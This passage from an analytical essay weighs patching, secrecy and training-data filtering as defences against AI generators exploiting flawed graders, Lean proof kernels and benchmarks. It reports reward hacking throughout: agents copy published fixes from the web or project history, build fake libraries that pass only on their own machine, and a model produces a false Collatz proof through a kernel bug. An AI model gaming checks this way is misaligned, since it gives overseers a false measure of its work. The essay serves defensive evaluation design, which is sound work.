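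The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), from 21 August, describes another restriction on inductive types, this time on irregular definitions that could appear in places the kernel didn't check. The stable version followed on 14 September, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more soundness issues. The developers found these through *AI adversarial testing*, in which models attack the software so that its developers can fix flaws before others exploit them.

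Three more flaws turned up a month after the August repairs, which suggests that others may remain. Their discovery also shows the benefit of publishing the code, since Hulin, Gopinathan, Chen and Trail of Bits all worked outside the team whose code they examined or did not need its permission. Developers can now test new checkers against the Lean Kernel Arena's free collection of invalid proofs, and its organizers are asking for more. A perfect score on a public collection means that a checker handles the known cases, and its developer may have repaired it with those cases in mind.

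### Patch speed, stale copies and unknown bugs

The developers repaired the Collatz bug very quickly once they knew about it, but by then an exploit had been in a public repository for three days. They responded similarly quickly to Trail of Bits. A developer opened a repair for part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the project adopted it within about three hours. The remaining disagreement between the two versions of the function took five days to resolve. A release candidate included the repair by 21 August, but people who install only stable releases had to wait for the September version.

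For most users, their own update schedule matters more than the developers' speed. Suppose that six usable bugs become public in a year, that each has a patch $r$ days later, and that a user installs updates every $u$ days. The average wait after a patch is $u/2$ days, so if the periods don't overlap, the share of the year in which the user has a publicly known bug is

$$\frac{6\,(r + u/2)}{365}$$

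| User installs updates | Patch after 2.4 hours | Patch after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Every week | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Every 30 days | 25% | 28% |

A user who updates once a month gains almost nothing from a patch being released within hours. If the user updates two checkers on the same day each month, both will tend to be out of date at the same time, so the calculation that assumes they are independent no longer applies.

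Full upgrades can break existing proofs. The August release changed some of Lean's default settings and included instructions for repairing code that stopped working. In July, the developers issued small releases for the individual soundness bugs, which users could install without waiting for the August changes. Nanoda reads exported proofs, so its users can replace it without changing the proofs. A grader's owner could install checker updates automatically every day, but would then have to protect the channel that delivers them, because a generator that could tamper with an update could defeat the checker without a soundness bug.

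None of this helps with a bug that only an attacker knows about. The formula starts counting when a bug becomes public, but the flaw may have existed for years before that. The Collatz disproof attracted attention because its conclusion was sensational. A false proof that a minor library function never overflows would look like thousands of other accepted proofs, so people might not examine it closely.

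Owners can limit the damage by keeping every accepted proof, along with the version of each checker that accepted it, and rechecking the whole collection after each repair. A competition can hold back a prize for a few months to allow time for these rechecks. This works because a repaired kernel will reject an old exploit as readily as a new one. Rechecking works less well for a grader used in training, because the undeserved rewards it identifies have already changed the model. The owner would have to retrain from a version saved before the first bad proof.

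## Choosing between the two as models read, search and discover more

The model behind the false Collatz proof either looked up the bug in nanoda or found it unaided, so filtering its training text would not have stopped it. For other checkers and models, training text may be the main source of exploits. How much an owner gains from filtering or hardening depends on how often a model succeeds with exploits it learned from training text, looked up or discovered itself.

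### A calculation with three routes

Let $t$ be the probability that a generator exploits a particular flaw because of its training text, $l$ the probability that it does so because it looked the flaw up, and $d$ the probability that it does so after discovering the flaw itself. If these are independent, the probability that it exploits the flaw by at least one route is

$$P = 1 - (1 - t)(1 - l)(1 - d)$$

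Filtering lowers only $t$, but a correct patch makes the flaw useless however the model learns of it. The table assumes that filtering cuts $t$ from 0.6 to 0.05. All of these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Generator | $l$ | $d$ | $P$ without filtering | $P$ with filtering | How reliable a patch must be to match filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, rarely finds flaws itself | 0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.145 | 77% |
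| Offline, often finds flaws itself | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 34% |
| Online, often finds flaws itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 15% |

The last column accounts for the chance that a patch doesn't work. In the first row, filtering reduces 0.64 to 0.145, so a patch is better only if it has more than a 77% chance of working. In the last row, a patch with a 20% chance of working is still better than filtering.

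Filtering reduces $P$ by $0.55\,(1-l)(1-d)$, which shrinks as either of the other routes becomes more productive. Better filters would do little to change this, since even a perfect one ($t = 0$) would leave probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.75.

Patching has a different limit, since nobody can patch a flaw that nobody has found. Suppose an offline generator faces a checker with five published flaws and two unknown ones. If $d$ is 0.1 for each flaw, the generator has a 63% chance of exploiting at least one of the seven after filtering, but 19% if the owner instead patches the five published flaws. If $d$ is 0.5, the chances are 99% and 75%. Patching the published flaws is still the better choice, but like filtering, it is inadequate against a generator that discovers flaws easily.

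The independence assumption is wrong in at least two ways. A generator with no disposition to exploit checkers won't use any of the routes, so the three probabilities tend to rise and fall together. Closing one route can also make a generator try another, because a generator that hasn't read about a flaw has more reason to search for it. In that case, filtering would achieve less than the table shows.

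### What models remember

Every model has a training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting text for pretraining. For a write-up published after that date, $t$ is zero unless later training stages include newer text, such as transcripts of other agents. For an older write-up, $t$ depends on whether the text was in the corpus and whether the model learned enough from it.

Two security studies suggest that present models often don't need to remember a published flaw to find it. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2023 and 2025 in software for AI agents, so a model could have read about many of them. For 20 of these, the team renamed functions and variables, removed comments and moved the vulnerable file. The share their system located fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. It should have fallen much further if the system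 had relied heavily on remembered names and file locations, although a model might still recognize the logic of the code.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used older vulnerabilities from 53 widely used projects and gave agents only the compiled programs. They saw no apparent memorization of specific vulnerabilities in the transcripts they inspected. Compiling removes most of the names that could trigger recall, so this result is weaker evidence about a checker whose source code the generator can read.

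### How often agents look things up

Agents with internet access often search for answers. The coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web in 57% of attempts and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

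About 63% of the successful attempts, or about 55% of all tasks, had used a retrieved repair. The score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking anything up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A model they tested had passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked the site. As they acknowledge, blocking retrieval doesn't stop a model from using memorized solutions, so some of the 237 may have come from training text.

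Jain concludes that newer models look up answers far more often, since the same restrictions lowered the earlier Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. Later results make a steady trend doubtful. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an open network, it downloaded the task's own project in only 25 of 642 runs, or about 4%. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had to discard early runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 71% of them. In Cursor's tests, the model also tried to cheat more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

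Hiding a task's origin offers only partial protection. *DoGBench* (2026) audited an earlier version of a benchmark for software documentation and found that 31% of runs retrieved the original change from the web, even though the designers had masked the project's identity. Another 6% copied other agents' work because the agents shared a machine. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), four of five combinations of model and software retrieved the original source code when they had network access, and all four scored higher than they did offline.

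Looking up answers also becomes easier as a benchmark ages and people copy it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web to help answer medical questions. Searches retrieved the answer to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older collection based on entrance exams, but only about 1% for MedXpertQA, a newer one. Age is probably not the only reason, because exam questions circulate widely on study sites. When an agent found a leaked answer, it usually adopted it quickly and abandoned its own reasoning.

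All of these studies measured searches for answers. An agent can use the same tools to search for a flaw, but it would first have to identify the checker, and write-ups of flaws are much rarer than copies of exam questions. So $l$ is probably lower for flaws than these rates, except where a bug report describes a popular harness.

$l$ is also the easiest quantity to control. Liu and Han, Dan and colleagues, and *DoGBench* now let the agent connect only to the model. However, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocks other connections at the network level, although their tasks come from old bugs with public fixes.

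Agents cut off from the network may try another exploit. In tests by Dan and colleagues, some agents that could not download a software library built a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. These fakes passed when the checker ran on the agent's machine and failed when it ran on a clean one. An owner who closes the network therefore also has to separate the checker from the agent.

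### How much a description still helps

Security researchers have measured something close to $d$ by comparing the success rates of agents given a description of a vulnerability with those of agents given none. The difference indicates how much a write-up helps an attacker, and so how much a defender could gain by withholding it.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given a description and 7% without one. The other nine language models tested exploited none. *CVE-Bench* (2025) reported a smaller gap. Agents could exploit up to 25% of a set of web vulnerabilities with descriptions and up to 13% without. One agent did better without descriptions because it was free to find an easier vulnerability than the one described.

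| Year and task | Model | With a description | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, exploit known vulnerabilities | GPT-4 | 87% | 7% |
| 2025, exploit web applications | Best result in each setting | 25% | 13% |
| 2026, exploit AI-agent software, with source code | gpt-5.1-codex | 88% | 59% |
| 2026, trigger a vulnerability in a compiled program | GPT-5.6 | 86% | 90% |
| 2026, the same task | Kimi K3 | 70% | 64% |

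The rows don't form a clean trend, because the tasks and the agents' tools changed along with the models. The third row comes from Liang and colleagues, whose setting most resembles an openly published checker. Their system could read all the code, but it had to attack a running program through the interface an outside attacker would use. A single general-purpose coding agent with the same model succeeded only 38% of the time without a description, or 46% with a larger budget, so part of the system's 59% comes from dividing the work between two agents. Discovery was still the harder part. In the run the team analysed in detail, 20 of the 29 failures occurred because the system never located the vulnerability.

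The last two rows need more careful reading because both groups in the experiment by Wijayadi and colleagues also received the repaired version of the program, which an attacker can compare with the original to see where to look. A description of the flaw added little to what that comparison revealed. When the researchers withheld the repaired version from GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks, the share of vulnerabilities it could trigger fell from 90% to 55%, and the share it could fully exploit from 25% to 10%. Information about a flaw still helps a strong model considerably, but in both 2026 studies agents located or exploited more than half of the vulnerabilities without it, except where they had to build a complete exploit from a compiled program.

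A value of 0.5 for $d$ is therefore plausible for a generator that can read the checker's code and has reason to attack it. It would be much too high for an ordinary evaluation in which the generator sees only the task and nobody asks it to cheat. The agents in these studies had instructions to attack, special tools and long budgets. GPT-5.6 triggered 18 of 20 vulnerabilities with maximum reasoning, at an average cost of about $31 per task, and 6 with no reasoning, at about $2 per task.

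More attempts also raise $d$. On 20 tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 would produce a full exploit for 11.7% of them in one attempt, 20% in two and 25% in three. If every attempt had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the figure after three would have been 31%, so the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning gives a generator thousands of attempts. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance.

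### Hours for a patch, a new model for a filter

The Lean developers repaired the Collatz bug an hour after the report, and Zhong and colleagues ran their automatic hardening of 100 KernelBench tasks for about 24 hours. Expert repair is slower. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend a total of 404 hours judging and repairing 200 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about two hours per task. They discarded 89 of the tasks, many because the tests were faulty and the engineers did not write new ones.

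Filtering takes longer than hardening to bring any benefit, because it changes no existing model and the developer has to pretrain a new one on the filtered text. The filtering step itself can be quick. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

A write-up of a checker flaw might appear in March, when the model in use has a training cutoff in January and its successor has a cutoff in June and a release date in December. Filtering the write-up out of training text makes no difference until December, because the current model was trained before it appeared. From March on, though, that model may look the flaw up or discover it at any time. If the owner patches the checker in March, then by the time the new model arrives, the filter could protect only copies of the checker that nobody has updated.

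There may be many such copies. Wijayadi and colleagues note that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, 3% of the popular secure websites in one survey were still vulnerable. Cursor's agents could find repairs in the stored history of SWE-bench projects partly because the company was using copies of the tasks from before the maintainers removed that history. Releasing a patch also makes unpatched copies less safe, because the repaired version helps attackers find the flaw.

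A patch written quickly may also be unreliable. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an existing vulnerability-repair benchmark, which tests each repair against a single crashing input. The model may have remembered the developers' repairs, or written patches that only suppress that crash. An owner who tests a patch the same way could easily overestimate its reliability, which is shown in the last column of the first table.

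### What could make filtering more valuable

If agents search more often and discover more flaws, filtering will prevent a smaller share of exploits. Better filtering can't reverse this. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but that only brings $t$ closer to zero.

A change in the other two quantities could reverse it. If developers and evaluators routinely kept generators offline, $l$ would be close to zero for most checkers. Better designs could also lower $d$, even for flaws that nobody has found. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding standard protections against memory errors but leaving the underlying vulnerabilities in place. GPT-5.6 then exploited only two of them, though part of the drop comes from chance and from technical failures in the test. Running a checker on a separate machine similarly blocks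 a whole class of exploits, including ones that nobody has described.

Testing with AI could have the same effect. As owners use models to find and repair easily discovered flaws, a larger share of the remaining flaws will be hard to discover. A write-up helps a generator much more with those flaws, which brings the situation back toward the first row of the first table. This would favour filtering only where owners can't patch the flaw after someone describes it.

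Finally, developers might train models that hardly ever exploit a checker, even when they know how. GPT-5.5's exploit rate of 0.4% with working examples in view suggests that this is possible in some settings. All three probabilities would then be low, and neither response would matter as much. But the owner of a checker can't rely on this, because the next generator may come from another developer.

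### The case for secrecy first

Suppose a team has written a new grader for a single offline evaluation in which each generator gets one attempt. Nothing about the grader is public, so $t$ and $l$ are zero for any flaw specific to it. The generator sees only the task, and nobody has told it to cheat, so $d$ is probably low. Hardening the grader could take weeks, and the patches might reject honest work. Keeping the grader private takes almost no effort and protects against flaws the team doesn't know about, which patches can't do.

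The October hardening study gives this argument some support, because Opus 5 could exploit the hardened KernelBench checkers only when it could read their code. But before hardening, strong models told to cheat succeeded in most of their attempts on KernelBench without seeing the code, so a checker may still need repairs even if its code is private.

A team that keeps its grader private can also publish it later, but it can't make published code secret again. So even a team that fully intends to harden its grader has a good reason to keep it private at first.

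A developer can't repair other people's graders, and many old benchmarks have no active maintainer, but a filter can cover write-ups of all their flaws at once.

The case for secrecy is strong for a short evaluation with few attempts, but only while those conditions last. In training, the generator makes thousands of attempts and each verdict reveals a little about the grader, so the owner has to find and repair flaws while the code is still secret. Otherwise, the same flaws will be there when the code leaks.

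### Measures for five situations

The table applies this reasoning to five people with different powers over the generator and the checker.

| Who is choosing | First measure | Second measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer who controls pretraining and the grader | Isolate and repair the grader, and keep the generator offline during training | In the next pretraining run, filter out write-ups of flaws that nobody can repair soon | Reward rises while scores from an independent grader do not |
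| A benchmark author who controls neither the model nor the corpus | Grade on a clean machine and require agents to work offline | Keep reference answers and final test values private | Scores drop when evaluators block the internet, or transcripts show copied answers |
| An operator of a proof checker | Install updates promptly and require two independent kernels to accept each proof | Keep accepted proofs and recheck them after every repair | The kernels disagree, or a repaired kernel rejects an old proof |
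| A user of a learned grader | Check everything that has an exact answer with ordinary code | Keep the rubric private, limit attempts and replace the rubric regularly | Scores rise while people who read the answers see no improvement |
| Someone whose task cannot be repaired | Remove the task from training and automatic scoring | If the task is indispensable, keep it private and offline, and have people read full transcripts | Scores on this task rise much faster than on similar tasks |

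Only the developer in the first row can filter training text. Repair still comes first because it affects the generator already in training, while filtering affects only the next one. Filtering is most useful for flaws in other people's checkers and for precise facts that a model would be unlikely to work out. The developer can test the filter by counting how often the new generator attempts exploits described only in the removed text.

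A benchmark author can keep one small part secret and publish the rest. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents speed up programs, lets agents test their work on one set of random inputs and generates the inputs for the final grade from a separate, secret seed. When the designers deliberately used fixed inputs instead, one program appeared to run 5,309 times faster because it had stored an earlier result. On new inputs, it was only 20 times faster. A benchmark author can still give reviewers reference solutions on request, as CAISI suggests.

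The author also needs a way to notice failures. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every successful attempt on its leaderboard and gives no credit for solutions an agent found on the internet. Transcripts can't show when a model remembered an answer, so the author should also compare scores on old tasks with scores on new ones of similar difficulty.

Secrecy does little to protect a proof checker, since the code is public and outsiders have found many of its bugs. A learned grader is harder to protect by either method. Its owner can't list all its flaws, and a generator in training will gradually learn what the grader rewards even if the rubric never leaks. Exact checks reduce the part of the score that depends on the learned grader, and a private rubric slows the generator in learning what earns reward on the rest.

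The person in the last row has the strongest reason to rely on secrecy, because no patch can separate honest from dishonest work when both leave the same evidence. A transcript may still show the difference, for example that an agent read the suspicious network addresses in the source code instead of capturing traffic. If the transcript doesn't show it either, a high score is not evidence that the generator did the work.
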